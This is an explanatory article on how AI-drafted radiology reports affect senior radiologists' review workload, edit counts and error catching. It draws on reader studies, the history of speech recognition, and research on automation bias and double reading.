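# AI-drafted radiology reports and the senior radiologist's review: effects on edits, sign-off time and checking

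## How radiology reports are drafted, checked and signed

A radiology report describes in writing what a medical image shows. It usually contains the findings, which describe the image, and the impression, a short conclusion that states what the findings mean for the patient. The doctors who ordered the scan often act on the report alone, so an error in it can lead to the wrong treatment.

In many hospitals, a junior radiologist, often a resident (a specialist in training), drafts each report, and a senior radiologist reviews, corrects and signs it. Some hospitals have now added an AI system that turns the image into report text within seconds. Its draft may go to the junior radiologist or straight to the radiologist who signs. The AI draft may reduce the senior radiologist's work or add more checking, depending on who does each step between the scan and the signature.

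### A chest radiograph in a two-stage hospital

When a patient with a cough needs a chest radiograph (an ordinary X-ray), a technologist positions the patient, takes the image and checks that it is sharp and properly exposed. A junior radiologist then opens the image at a workstation, reads the patient's history, looks at any earlier scans, and dictates or types a draft report. The submitted draft waits in a queue for a senior radiologist, who compares it with the image, edits it where needed and signs it electronically. Signing makes the report final and releases it.

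*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence in Chinese hospitals, where the signed report immediately enters the hospital information system and patients can read it in an app, at a self-service terminal or on paper. Two large Beijing hospitals handle CT scans in the same two stages, according to *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (Liu, Wu and colleagues).

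The senior radiologist checks the report for accuracy (whether the text matches the image) and compliance (whether the report meets the required diagnostic and reporting standards). Bai and colleagues call this step "dual validation". In their procedure, one junior drafts and one senior reviews, so "dual" could refer to the two doctors or to the two things the senior checks. The two readings are not independent, because the senior can see the junior's conclusions while looking at the image.

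At University Hospital Basel, Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, compared 78,625 reports as submitted by residents with the signed versions. Seniors added or deleted 4.1 words per report on average. The average was 6.4 for CT and 6.7 for MRI, but only 0.2 for radiographs. The words they changed most often were "right", "left", "one" and "none". Speech recognition easily confuses the German words for the last two, "eine" and "keine", and the error makes the report say that a finding is absent when it is present.

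The Basel count probably understates the seniors' contribution, because residents went through each case with an attending before submitting the version that the researchers used as their starting point. Even so, a better draft of a radiograph report would save a senior from changing only a few words. Most of the time a senior could save on such reports is time spent looking at the images and reading the draft.

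Beginners' reports on more complex scans need far more correction. In *Evaluation of radiology residents' reporting skills using large language models*, Atsukawa, Tatekawa and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the changes that seniors made to 900 CT and MRI reports by nine first-year residents in Japan. In the residents' first three months, seniors added a missing abnormal finding to 61% of reports and deleted findings from 29%. By the last three months of the year, those shares had fallen to 46% and 20%. Seniors changed the interpretation or diagnosis less often, in 13% and then 8% of reports, though GPT-4o agreed less well with human radiologists when classifying these changes.

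Few studies have directly measured the senior's review time. *基于放射诊断报告审核时长评价医生工作负荷* (2025), a study of radiologists' workload at West China Hospital, used 1.8 million records of CT and MRI report reviews from 2019 to 2021. Median review time ranged from 1.42 minutes for a bone density measurement to 11.03 minutes for a contrast MRI of the liver. The median for a plain abdominal CT was 2 minutes. The published figures don't cover radiographs or AI drafts, but they show that reviewing a report can take substantial work.

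### One radiologist, or a resident and an attending

Elsewhere one radiologist reads the images, dictates the report and signs it, and no second radiologist sees the text before release. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied AI drafts in this setting at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in the United States. They excluded every case involving a trainee.

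American teaching hospitals have their own version of the two-stage process, in which the senior is called the attending. *Teaching Physician Services* (2011), a manual text from CMS, the agency that runs the public insurance programme Medicare, sets out what the attending must do for Medicare to pay when a resident has prepared and signed the interpretation. The attending must state that he or she personally reviewed both the image and the interpretation, and must either agree with the interpretation or edit it. Medicare does not pay for a countersignature alone. UTHealth Houston's *Teaching Physician Attestations* gives its doctors a model sentence in which the attending confirms having looked at both the CT scan and the resident's reading of it.

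The order of events also varies. Under a University of Toledo policy (2023), residents go through films with an attending during working hours and dictate afterwards, so some corrections happen in conversation and leave no trace in the text. At night the resident gives a preliminary interpretation alone and the attending reviews it later. Doctors treat patients in the meantime. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) examined a British hospital where doctors used residents' provisional CT and MRI reports to manage patients overnight, before the consultant (the senior radiologist) had issued a final version.

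Some departments withhold every report until the final signature. *Subspecialized radiological reporting reduces radiology report turnaround time* describes one of these. CT and MRI reports there needed a board-certified radiologist, but experienced residents could sign radiograph reports themselves, so a chest radiograph might never reach a senior radiologist.

### Where AI text can enter

Janus-Pro-CXR, the system that Bai and colleagues tested, drafts a full report for the junior to edit. It runs on a separate computer, receives the radiograph and a brief history over the local network, and sends back a report that the radiologist pastes into the reporting software. The exchange takes about three seconds. The junior is supposed to check each sentence against the image, and the senior then checks the edited report in the usual way. If the junior does this well, the senior gets a draft that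 a human has already checked. But the edited report mixes the AI system's sentences with the junior's, so the senior can no longer assume that each sentence was written by someone who had looked at the image.

A full draft can also go straight to the radiologist who signs. At Northwestern, it appears in a template in the reporting software for the radiologist to verify and edit. Huang and colleagues compare this to an attending editing a trainee's report. The editing is similar, but a trainee has already examined the images and can explain a doubtful phrase, whereas the radiologist who opens an AI draft may be the first doctor to interpret the images. In hospitals where a junior radiologist drafts the report and a senior one reviews it, this arrangement would remove the junior's step. Bai and colleagues list this arrangement as future work.

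In a narrower use of AI, the radiologist reads the images and dictates the findings, and a language model condenses them into an impression. Whoever dictated the findings then compares the two texts to check that the impression follows from the findings. In hospitals where a junior radiologist drafts the report and a senior reviews it, the senior still has to compare both the findings and the impression with the images, because anything the junior missed will also be missing from the impression.

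Detection tools contribute text about one kind of abnormality. The tools in the two Beijing hospitals mark lung nodules (small rounded spots) on chest CT, record their number, size and position, and generate report text about them. The junior has to confirm those nodules and search the rest of the scan unaided. The senior reviews the complete report and can consult the same output. Sharing this output makes the two checks less independent, so both doctors may miss a nodule that the tool misses. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output without checking it enough, increases this risk.

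### What studies measure

Researchers have used several measures to judge these arrangements, and each describes a different part of the work.

| Measure | What it records | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting time | Time from opening the images to submitting the first version | The work of whoever drafts |
| Review time | Time from the senior opening a submitted draft to signing it | The senior's work |
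| Turnaround time | Time until the report is final, including waiting | The department as a whole |
| Edit distance | Amount of text changed between draft and final report, often in words | Corrections that somebody made |
| Acceptance rate | Share of drafts that a reader judges usable; in some studies, only those needing no change | The reader's opinion of the draft |
| Addenda | Corrections or additions after signing | Problems that somebody noticed later |

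The studies use different terms from these. Liu and colleagues measure "report-drafting time", from loading the CT images to clicking the Submit button. Bai and colleagues use "reading time" for the time the junior takes to examine the radiograph and complete a report. Both measures cover the junior's work, so neither shows how long the senior's review takes. Huang and colleagues measure "documentation time" in a workflow where the same person edits and signs the report, so their figure combines any time saved on dictation with any time added by checking the draft.

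Turnaround time needs a stated starting point. The study of subspecialised reporting measured it from image acquisition to the first signature and, separately, to the second. China's official quality indicators for radiology, *放射影像专业医疗质量控制指标* (2024), measure it from the start of the patient's examination to the formal issue of the report, and include the share of emergency reports that hospitals finish within two hours. Either interval can include a long wait in a queue, and when it does, faster reading by one doctor may hardly shorten the total.

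Studies also count edits differently. The Basel researchers counted changed words per report. Huang and colleagues calculated a word error rate, which divides the number of words substituted, added or deleted by the number of words in the AI draft. Converting between the two measures requires the length of the reports, since two changed words are 20% of a ten-word draft but only 1% of a 200-word one.

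None of these measures shows directly whether a draft was right. For that, it helps to separate two types of error. An omission error is a finding that is visible on the images but missing from the draft. A commission error is a finding that the draft states and the images do not support. Suppose a chest radiograph shows a little fluid around the right lung and a one-centimetre nodule in the upper left lung, and nothing else of note. An invented draft might read:

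> Heart size normal. Small right pleural effusion. Patchy consolidation at the left base. No pneumothorax.
> Impression: Left basal pneumonia. Small right pleural effusion.

The effusion (the fluid) is correct. Reporting the consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or pus, is a commission error that led to a false diagnosis of pneumonia in the impression. Leaving out the nodule, which could be an early cancer, is an omission error.

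These two mistakes require different checks. The false consolidation comes with a location, so the senior can look at the left base, find it clear and delete the sentence. The draft omits the nodule, so to find it the senior has to search the whole radiograph, much as if there were no draft. That search takes the same effort even when the draft has no errors. The verification burden is the time and attention a reader needs to check a draft against the images and correct it.

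*Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents* divides residents' errors into misses and errors of interpretation. An error of interpretation can both add a finding and leave one out. For example, a draft that calls a collapsed part of the lung pneumonia adds pneumonia and omits the collapse. To learn how often readers catch mistakes, researchers can place them in drafts on purpose, as seeded errors. They usually do so in a reader study, an experiment in which radiologists read a fixed set of cases with and without an aid.

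Developers hope that better drafts will help seniors as well as juniors. Bai and colleagues suggest that clearer diagnostic suggestions may reduce the changes seniors need to make and speed up their review, though their trial timed only the juniors. Liu and colleagues note that earlier work on the same nodule system found stable diagnostic accuracy after senior review, and they take this as a sign that AI-assisted drafting does not substantially burden seniors. This is weak evidence about workload, because seniors could have kept accuracy stable by working harder. A junior who saves time by checking the AI draft less closely would leave more of its errors for the senior to find.

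## When a draft saves the reviewer time, and why fewer edits can mislead

A draft saves a doctor some writing but adds some checking. Simple arithmetic shows when it saves time overall, and for whom. The worked examples below use invented numbers; measured figures appear with their sources.

### Checking a draft compared with writing a report

Someone has to read the images whether or not a draft exists, so that time cancels out of the comparison. Only the work on the text remains. Let C be the time needed to compose a report from scratch, V the time needed to check a draft's text, q the share of drafts that need correction, and F the average time needed to correct one of those. The average report then costs V + qF with a draft and C without one, so the draft saves time only if

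V + qF < C

which is the same as saying that q must be below (C − V)/F.

Suppose a radiologist takes 60 seconds to write a short radiograph report, 20 seconds to check a draft, and another 50 to fix a faulty one. If 40% of drafts are faulty, the average time per report is 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 40 seconds, a saving of 20. Drafts save time as long as fewer than 80% are faulty. If checking takes 45 seconds instead, as it might for a long CT report, that limit falls to 30%. At a 40% fault rate, using drafts would then take five seconds longer per report than writing from scratch.

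The reader spends the checking time V on every report but the correction time F only on faulty drafts. In this example, cutting ten seconds from the checking time saves as much time as lowering the share of faulty drafts by 20 percentage points. A developer may therefore help readers more by making drafts shorter and easier to compare with the image than by making them slightly more accurate. F should rarely exceed C, the time needed to dictate a new report, because a reader can delete a hopeless draft and start over, though the time spent discovering that it was hopeless is still lost.

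All of this assumes that the reader finds every faulty draft. A reader who skims spends less time checking and, because they notice fewer faults, less time correcting. In the radiograph example, where 40% of drafts are faulty, if the reader checks each draft for only 10 seconds and notices half of the faulty ones, the average time falls to 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20 seconds. The saving doubles from 20 seconds to 40, but one signed report in five contains an uncorrected fault. Researchers who timed this reader without examining the signed reports would see the larger saving and miss the faults.

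### Adding the senior radiologist

The inequality applies to a radiologist working alone and to a junior, since both would otherwise write the report themselves. It does not apply to the senior in dual validation, who receives a draft either way and so never spends the time C. The senior gains only if a draft the junior prepared with AI takes less time to check and correct than one the junior wrote unaided. Fewer faults would reduce correction time, but longer text would increase checking time, as would doubt about whether anyone had compared a given sentence with the image.

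If the junior saves time and the senior loses some, the hospital as a whole gains only if

junior's saving > w × senior's added time

where w is the cost of a senior minute divided by the cost of a junior minute. Say the junior saves 60 seconds per report and the senior needs 20 more. With w at 2, the hospital gains the equivalent of 20 junior seconds. With w at 3 it gains nothing.

Salaries give a first estimate of w but can understate it, because when drafts queue for a senior, the senior's speed limits the whole department's output. A senior who takes two minutes per review, the median for a plain abdominal CT at West China Hospital, can review 30 reports an hour. Twenty extra seconds on each would reduce that to about 26, however fast the juniors worked.

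### The precedent of speech recognition

Radiology has already been through one such transfer of work. For decades, radiologists dictated their reports and transcriptionists typed them. Then speech recognition software began producing the text, and radiologists corrected it. *Speech Recognition Technology Shows Promise for Better Radiology Reports*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), notes that good transcriptionists also spotted errors and omissions and sent reports back before release. Without them, the radiologist alone did the final check of content and syntax. Weiss, in *Speech recognition*, warned that the software might partly shift costs instead of saving them, because radiologists now did the editing that transcriptionists had been paid to do.

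*Voice Recognition Dictation* (Pezzullo, Tung and colleagues, 2007) compared speech recognition with transcription. Reports took 50% longer to dictate with speech recognition, although they were 24% shorter. Before sign-off, 90% of them contained errors, compared with 10% of transcribed reports. After sign-off, 35% still contained errors. Based on average salaries, the paper estimated that speech recognition cost an extra $6.10 per case.

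Strahan and Schneider-Kolsky (2010), in *Voice recognition versus transcriptionist*, found a similar slowdown in MRI, though they could calculate output for only one radiologist, who completed about a third fewer reports an hour with speech recognition (8.6) than with a transcriptionist (13.3). With a transcriptionist, the average turnaround from dictation to final approval was 89 hours for one radiologist and 38.9 for another. With speech recognition it was zero, because reports no longer waited for a typist, and patients' doctors got them days earlier. A manager who watched only turnaround would have missed the slowdown. Many managers do watch turnaround, which *Radiology reporting* describes as a measure of departmental performance that often takes no account of report quality.

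Having someone proofread machine-drafted text first can save time for the radiologist who signs the report. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center tried this by having transcriptionists proofread the text from its speech-recognition software. Radiologists needed about 27 seconds to edit and sign a report straight from the software, and 11 seconds after a transcriptionist had proofread it, according to *Transcriptionist proofreaders ease transition to speech recognition* (2006), an account of a conference talk on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

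The transcriptionists proofread 18 reports an hour, or one every 200 seconds, to save the radiologist 16 seconds per report. On wages alone, this saves money only if a radiologist's time costs more than 12.5 times as much as a transcriptionist's. In the team's abstract, *Introducing Speech Recognition Technology without Disrupting Radiologist Efficiency* (Crane, Branstetter and colleagues, 2005), proofreading is three times as fast as transcribing, whereas the talk's figures imply 1.8 times. The faster speed would lower the threshold to about 7.5. Neither calculation counts the errors that a proofreader would catch and a hurried radiologist would miss, and catching those may be a better reason to employ a proofreader than saving the radiologist time.

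AI drafts are probably harder to check than dictated text, because the radiologist has to work out from the images what the report should say. A radiologist correcting their own dictation already knows this.

### The same edits, safer or less safe reports

When several people check a document in turn, each leaves some errors for the next, and the number of corrections can be a poor guide to how many errors remain. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* examined three versions of notes by 144 physicians from a wide range of specialties. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reported that the machine text had 7.4 errors per 100 words, the transcriptionist's version 0.4 and the signed version 0.3. The transcriptionists had removed about 95% of the errors. The physicians made few further corrections, removing roughly a quarter of the rest,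 and 42.4% of the signed notes still contained at least one error. The physicians may have trusted text that someone had already corrected, or the remaining errors may have been the hardest to see.

A hospital that counts its seniors' edits faces the same difficulty. Suppose a senior reviews 100 draft reports containing 30 errors. The senior catches 60% of the errors and makes one edit for each, so there are 18 edits and 12 errors remain in the signed reports. The hospital then introduces AI drafts, and the count falls to 12 edits. The senior may trust the new drafts and now catch only 40% of the same 30 errors, or the drafts may have improved and contain only 20 errors, of which the senior still catches 60%.

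| Situation | Errors reaching the senior | Share caught | Edits | Errors in signed reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI drafts | 30 | 60% | 18 | 12 |
| Same number of errors, more trust | 30 | 40% | 12 | 18 |
| Better drafts, same care | 20 | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| Better drafts, more trust | 20 | 40% | 8 | 12 |

Twelve edits can therefore leave either 18 errors or 8 uncorrected. If the drafts improve but the senior radiologist also checks less carefully, edits fall by more than half, to 8, while patients receive just as many wrong reports as before, because the weaker checking cancels the benefit of the better drafts.

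The number of edits equals the number of errors multiplied by the share caught, so neither figure can be worked out from the edit count alone. Someone has to count the errors independently, either by rereading signed reports against the images or by planting known errors in drafts. Acceptance rates have the same weakness, since a senior radiologist may leave a draft unchanged because it is right or because they did not check it carefully enough.

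A fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40% is plausible. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises a mammography experiment in which wrong AI suggestions cut very experienced readers' share of correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Real edit counts are harder still to interpret, because senior radiologists also change wording that isn't wrong. Vosshenrich and colleagues note that comparing drafts with final reports word by word reveals undesired reporting habits as well as errors. An AI system that used the department's preferred phrases would reduce such edits without making reports more accurate.

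### When both doctors read the same text

Dual validation protects patients because an error reaches the final report only if two doctors miss it. If the junior overlooks 20% of findings and the senior, reading independently, also overlooks 20%, both will overlook only 4% of findings (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

Multiplying the two miss rates is valid only if the senior's misses are independent of the junior's. Even without AI they are partly related, since a faint nodule is hard for everyone to see. A shared AI draft that omits the nodule strengthens the link by drawing both doctors' attention to the same other parts of the scan. Suppose each doctor still overlooks 20% of findings overall, but the senior now overlooks 60% of those the junior overlooked. Both doctors then miss 12 findings in 100, three times as many as before. Testing them separately would not reveal the increase, because their individual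 miss rates have not changed.

Breast screening data show how one reader's opinion can affect another's. Two readers examine each mammogram, and some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed data on 1.1 million women at 43 English screening centres. Among women attending for the first time, when the first reader wanted a recall for more tests, the second reader agreed in 74.7% of cases if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader did not want a recall, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of the women either way.

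The influence was modest and appeared only when the first reader had flagged the case. If AI drafts worked the same way, false findings would spread from one reader to the next more easily than omissions. But unlike a yes-or-no recall decision, a full draft also affects where the reader looks in the image, so its omissions may matter more.

It is less clear how much the lost independence harmed patients. Cooper and colleagues found no clear difference in cancer detection. Their comparison was observational, and first readers also recalled fewer women at centres where their decisions were hidden from the second reader. Hiding a decision from the second reader cannot affect the first, so other differences between centres must explain part of the pattern. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which screening found 83% of cancers when the first reader's decision was hidden from the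 second and 76% when it was visible. That programme had no further reader to settle disagreements, and hiding the decisions also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

Hospital nurses' double-checks of medication have a similar problem. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes observations in which nurses did more than 90% of the required checks, but only about 1% fully independently. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse's check, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. A hospital can therefore follow a two-person rule closely and still get little protection from it. Reading a scan is a different task from comparing a dose with an order, so the size of the effect may differ in radiology.

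### Rare errors and difficult checks

As drafts improve, finding each remaining error takes more checking time. If one draft in five contains an error and each check takes 20 seconds, a reader who catches every error spends 100 seconds checking for each one found. If one draft in fifty contains an error, that rises to 1,000 seconds, or almost 17 minutes. A senior radiologist with a full queue has an understandable reason to spend that time on something else, even though the one error might be a missed cancer.

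Research on automation supports this account of a choice under pressure. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) discusses other researchers' argument that operators knowingly rely on an imperfect aid to save their attention for other work.

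Knowing that an automated aid can fail does not always stop people from relying on it too much. In flight-simulation experiments that Alberdi and colleagues describe, the experimenters told participants that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were fully reliable. Many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it, and people with the imperfect aid made more errors than people without an aid.

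Readers can also miss findings for reasons other than complacency. Alberdi and colleagues found that software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms helped some readers on some cases and led others into errors, including readers who said they distrusted it. They suggest that a reader may search less of the image, or may demand stronger signs of cancer before acting on an unmarked area. They also suggest that dismissing false marks leaves less time for the rest of the search. By the same reasoning, a draft that wrongly reports pneumonia could contribute to a missed nodule elsewhere in the lung, even if the senior radiologist deletes the error.

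How hard a draft is to verify probably matters too. Researchers call this verification complexity, and it varies greatly between sentences of the same report. Checking "small right pleural effusion" means looking at one place. Checking "no suspicious nodules" on a chest CT means scrolling through both lungs, and checking "unchanged since March" means opening another scan. The sentences that take longest to check are therefore often those that report no abnormality or no change.

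Evidence is mixed on whether people over-rely on automation more when its output is harder to check. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, note that people over-rely on automation even when they have only one task, which has led researchers to suspect that over-reliance arises partly because the output is difficult to check. But in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with prescribing software, neither more complex tasks nor interruptions changed the number of errors due to over-reliance. This result weakens the idea but doesn't settle it, because the alert for a complex prescription may not be hard to check.

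Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, alone and then with AI estimates. A time limit made the experts rely on the AI more and made their errors larger, which a count of mistakes alone would not have shown. It did not make them abandon correct judgements for wrong AI advice more often.

### Costs and benefits outside the model

The time model treats image-reading time as fixed, but a draft can change it. A correct draft may point the senior to a fracture they would have overlooked, a benefit that appears in neither V nor F. It may also lead the senior to stop searching too soon, in which case the time saved comes from reading the images less carefully rather than from writing less. The error table gives a wrong measurement of a harmless cyst the same weight as a missed tumour, so even if the count of remaining errors were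 accurate, the errors would still need to be sorted by severity.

Corrections also help train residents. Comparing the draft with the final version lets residents see their recurring errors, as Vosshenrich and colleagues point out, and helps attendings teach when they cannot review the case with the resident. Residents may learn less from the changes when the attending is correcting an AI system's sentences.

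An average time saving can hide the information most useful to a hospital, which is what kinds of exam drafts speed up. For example, if drafts saved 20 seconds on each of 90 simple radiographs but added three minutes to each of 10 complicated CT scans, the gain and the loss would both be 30 minutes, and the average saving would be zero. The hospital could keep the whole gain by using drafts only for the radiographs.

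## Reader studies of time, acceptance and editing

Reader studies isolate the effect of a draft better than hospital records do, because the radiologists and the images stay the same. Most of the main studies of AI drafts timed radiologists who would otherwise have written the text themselves. The time savings they report therefore apply to drafting, or to a radiologist working alone. None of them timed a senior radiologist checking a report that a junior had prepared with AI.

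### Chest radiographs with and without a draft

In March 2025, Eun Kyoung Hong of Mass General Brigham in Boston and colleagues published a study in the journal *Radiology* in which five radiologists read 758 chest radiographs twice. They wrote the first reports unaided, and in a later session they started from drafts by AIRead, a model from the Seoul company Soombit.ai. Reading time fell 42%, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, according to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*.

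The radiologists saved this time while increasing their sensitivity (the share of real abnormalities they reported) from 84.3% to 90.8% for an abnormal outline of the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, and from 77.7% to 87.4% for lesions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. Two other radiologists, each with over 20 years of experience, scored the quality of the reports. The median score was 4.5 out of 5 in both sessions, although scores improved overall.

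One of the five radiologists became slower with the drafts. Hong and colleagues described this reader as sceptical of the AI reports throughout, while the others tended to accept them. A reader who doubts every sentence has to examine the image as fully as before and then check the text. Some senior radiologists may well work this way, but an average over five readers gives little indication of how many.

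The order of the sessions is a bigger problem. MedImaging's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* notes that the design was sequential. The radiologists had therefore already seen the images and practised the task by the time the drafts appeared, and some of the 14.4 seconds may be due to practice. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* also records that the study's corresponding author disclosed employment with the company that made the model.

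### Why acceptance rose

Hong and colleagues published another study in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* (JACR) in September 2025. Five radiologists read 756 public chest radiographs with drafts from the model KARA-CXR that described the findings but gave no impression. Reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts they approved without revision rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*.

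Both comparisons are between the start and end of the study. The 6.5-second difference therefore reflects how readers changed as they got used to the drafts, and doesn't measure how long the same reports would have taken to write unaided. If readers in the *Radiology* study sped up by a similar amount through practice alone, practice would account for almost half of the time saved there.

The two studies are also closely related. They share a lead author and use almost the same number of public radiographs. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* names Soombit.ai as the maker of KARA-CXR too.

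Radiologists in the JACR study may have read faster over time because they learned where findings appear in a draft and which phrases need a second look. They may have approved more drafts because they came to trust them. If they only stopped rewording sentences that were already correct, they saved time without harming patients. But they may also have compared the drafts with the images less carefully and missed more errors.

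The extra approvals explain very little of the time saved. They amount to 5.6 drafts in every 100, so each would have had to save 116 seconds to lower the average by 6.5 seconds, but a whole reading took only about 26 seconds at the start. The radiologists must have become faster on many other radiographs too, probably in large part through practice. We can't tell from the published times whether they were handling the text more efficiently or spending less time on the image.

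Hong and colleagues wrote that the growing comfort with unmodified drafts "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy of the final reports", and they called for prospective studies of whether long exposure changes what radiologists will accept. Other researchers have since tested for weaker checking by planting errors in drafts and by recording where readers look.

### What counts as acceptable

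Acceptance rates depend partly on a study's standard. The JACR study counted a draft as accepted only if it was left unedited. In a study of the same model, KARA-CXR, described by AuntMinnie, seven chest radiologists judged whether each report was clinically acceptable. ReachMD, describing what appears to be the same study, gives acceptability rates of 88.4% for the AI reports and 89.2% for radiologists' reports. The AI reports did less well under a stricter criterion.

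The acceptance rate for AI reports has to be judged against the rate for human reports. In Hong, Ham and colleagues' *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical value of a domain-specific multimodal generative AI model* (2025), a third study from the same group, readers accepted AI reports in 70.5% of ratings and radiologists' reports in 73.3%. For a senior who would otherwise receive a human draft, the relevant figure is the gap of about three percentage points. The JACR study had no such comparison, so its 60.2% could represent drafts much worse than a junior's or roughly as good.

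Acceptance also depends on what the image shows. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) reports that radiologists in the JACR study found drafts acceptable for 68.9% of normal radiographs and 52.6% of abnormal ones. Time savings can also be larger for normal images. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a prospective study of 18,680 chest radiographs in which AI support cut reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds when the AI found nothing. When there were findings, reading took 18.4 seconds without AI and 18.6 with it. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, another prospective study, found its largest gain on normal chest radiographs, where the median time fell from two minutes to 12 seconds.

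Readers approve normal draft reports fastest. This helps a department that reads many normal radiographs, but it is risky because an AI system that misses the only abnormality on a radiograph also drafts a normal report.

### Editing an impression

*An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation* (Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) is often used as the counter-example to these savings, though it measured something narrower than its results appear to show. Serapio and colleagues trained T5, an open language model much weaker than today's, to write impressions from the rest of the report. Five chest radiologists then reviewed 60 chest CT reports without seeing the scans. Forty reports had the model's impression and 20 had the original from the signed report. The radiologists rated each impression and could edit it.

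Readers spent an average of 18.29 seconds editing the model's impressions and 12.20 seconds editing the originals, but this difference was not statistically significant (P = .13). They changed an average of 12.32 words in the model's impressions and 5.74 in the originals, a statistically significant difference (P = .003).

Nobody in this study wrote an impression from scratch, so it can't show that correcting an AI impression takes longer than writing one. The comparison is closer to the position of a senior radiologist, who receives a draft whether the AI or a junior wrote it. It was also a hard test for the AI, because two doctors had normally worked on the human impression before the readers saw it. At the hospital that supplied the reports, residents prepare them and attendings revise and sign them. An ordinary junior's draft would probably have needed more correction.

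Without looking at the scan, experienced radiologists changed about six words (5.74) in impressions that a colleague had already signed, nearly as many as seniors at Basel changed in a whole CT report. Much of that editing probably reflected preference.

The difference in editing between AI and human impressions depended on the type of case. For acute findings, editing took 10.94 seconds with the model's text and 11.62 with the radiologist's. For a mixed group that included lung nodules and interstitial lung disease (scarring or inflammation of the lung tissue), readers spent 23.55 seconds and changed 18.11 words with the model's text, compared with 9.24 seconds and 2.54 words with the radiologist's. These figures are imprecise because the group contained only seven of the human impressions. Still, a model may plausibly handle an urgent question with a clear answer better than a case in which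 the radiologist must weigh several minor findings.

Readers also changed more words when the radiologist's original impression was short. They changed an average of 15.07 words of the model's version when the original had 27 words or fewer, compared with 7.71 when the original was long. The model may have included details that the readers cut as unnecessary.

An impression could plausibly be slower to fix than to write, though Serapio and colleagues did not test this. A radiologist who has just dictated the findings usually knows the conclusion already. At 150 spoken words a minute, a 30-word impression takes 12 seconds to dictate. To check an AI version, the radiologist has to read it, compare it with the findings, look for omissions, and decide whether the most urgent point comes first and the degree of doubt is right. If the emphasis is wrong, changing a few words won't fix it. Dictation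 takes so little time that even a modest amount of checking cancels out the time saved.

An AI impression is more useful when the conclusion is difficult. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six radiologists the written findings from 500 brain MRI reports, again without the scans, and asked for the diagnoses. When the radiologists had suggested diagnoses and reasoning from the language model DeepSeek-R1, their reading time fell from 61 to 53 seconds, and the share of reports they diagnosed correctly rose from 74.6% to 90.6%.

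In one case, a radiologist with two years of experience mistook a brain abscess for a tumour. Six weeks later, the radiologist read the findings again with the model's reasoning and made the correct diagnosis, in 56 seconds instead of 69. A senior would otherwise have to find and explain this kind of mistake.

The AI's help led to a different diagnostic impression in 128 of the 500 reports, and 24 of those changes were wrong. A senior radiologist reviewing such impressions would see fewer errors overall, but some would be errors that the junior had not made alone. In both impression studies, the radiologists worked from findings that someone else had written, so neither they nor the model could have discovered a lesion that the findings omitted.

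### CT scans of the chest and abdomen

The best-designed experiment on full CT reports is a crossover study. In *Astra*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the model of that name on 40 chest and 40 abdominal scans from Chinese hospitals. For each body region, two junior radiologists (licensed for less than five years) and two mid-level ones (five to ten years) drafted the reports. Each radiologist drafted half the reports with the model and half without it, then swapped the halves after a two-week break, so practice could not favour one condition, as it could in Hong's *Radiology* study.

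| Scan and readers | Drafting time without AI | Drafting time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, junior | 379.5 s | 271.5 s | 108 s (28%) |
| Chest, mid-level | 539 s | 373 s | 166 s (31%) |
| Abdomen, junior | 467 s | 391.5 s | 75.5 s (16%) |
| Abdomen, mid-level | 442.5 s | 415 s | 27.5 s (6%) |

Each row is based on only two people. The mid-level radiologists took much longer than the juniors on unaided chest reports, which suggests that personal habits matter as much as experience here.

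The model improved the quality of abdominal reports more than the speed of writing them. A senior radiologist who did not know which reports had involved AI scored those written with the model about 11% higher for completeness and about 9% higher for accuracy. The model listed findings that unaided radiologists tend to overlook, such as small kidney cysts, bone lesions and hardening of the aorta. Wang, Chen and colleagues think checking these extra suggestions used up much of the time the drafts saved. In one published example, the model missed a small pouch in the windpipe wall and the radiologist missed a tiny lung nodule, but their combined report covered nearly everything.

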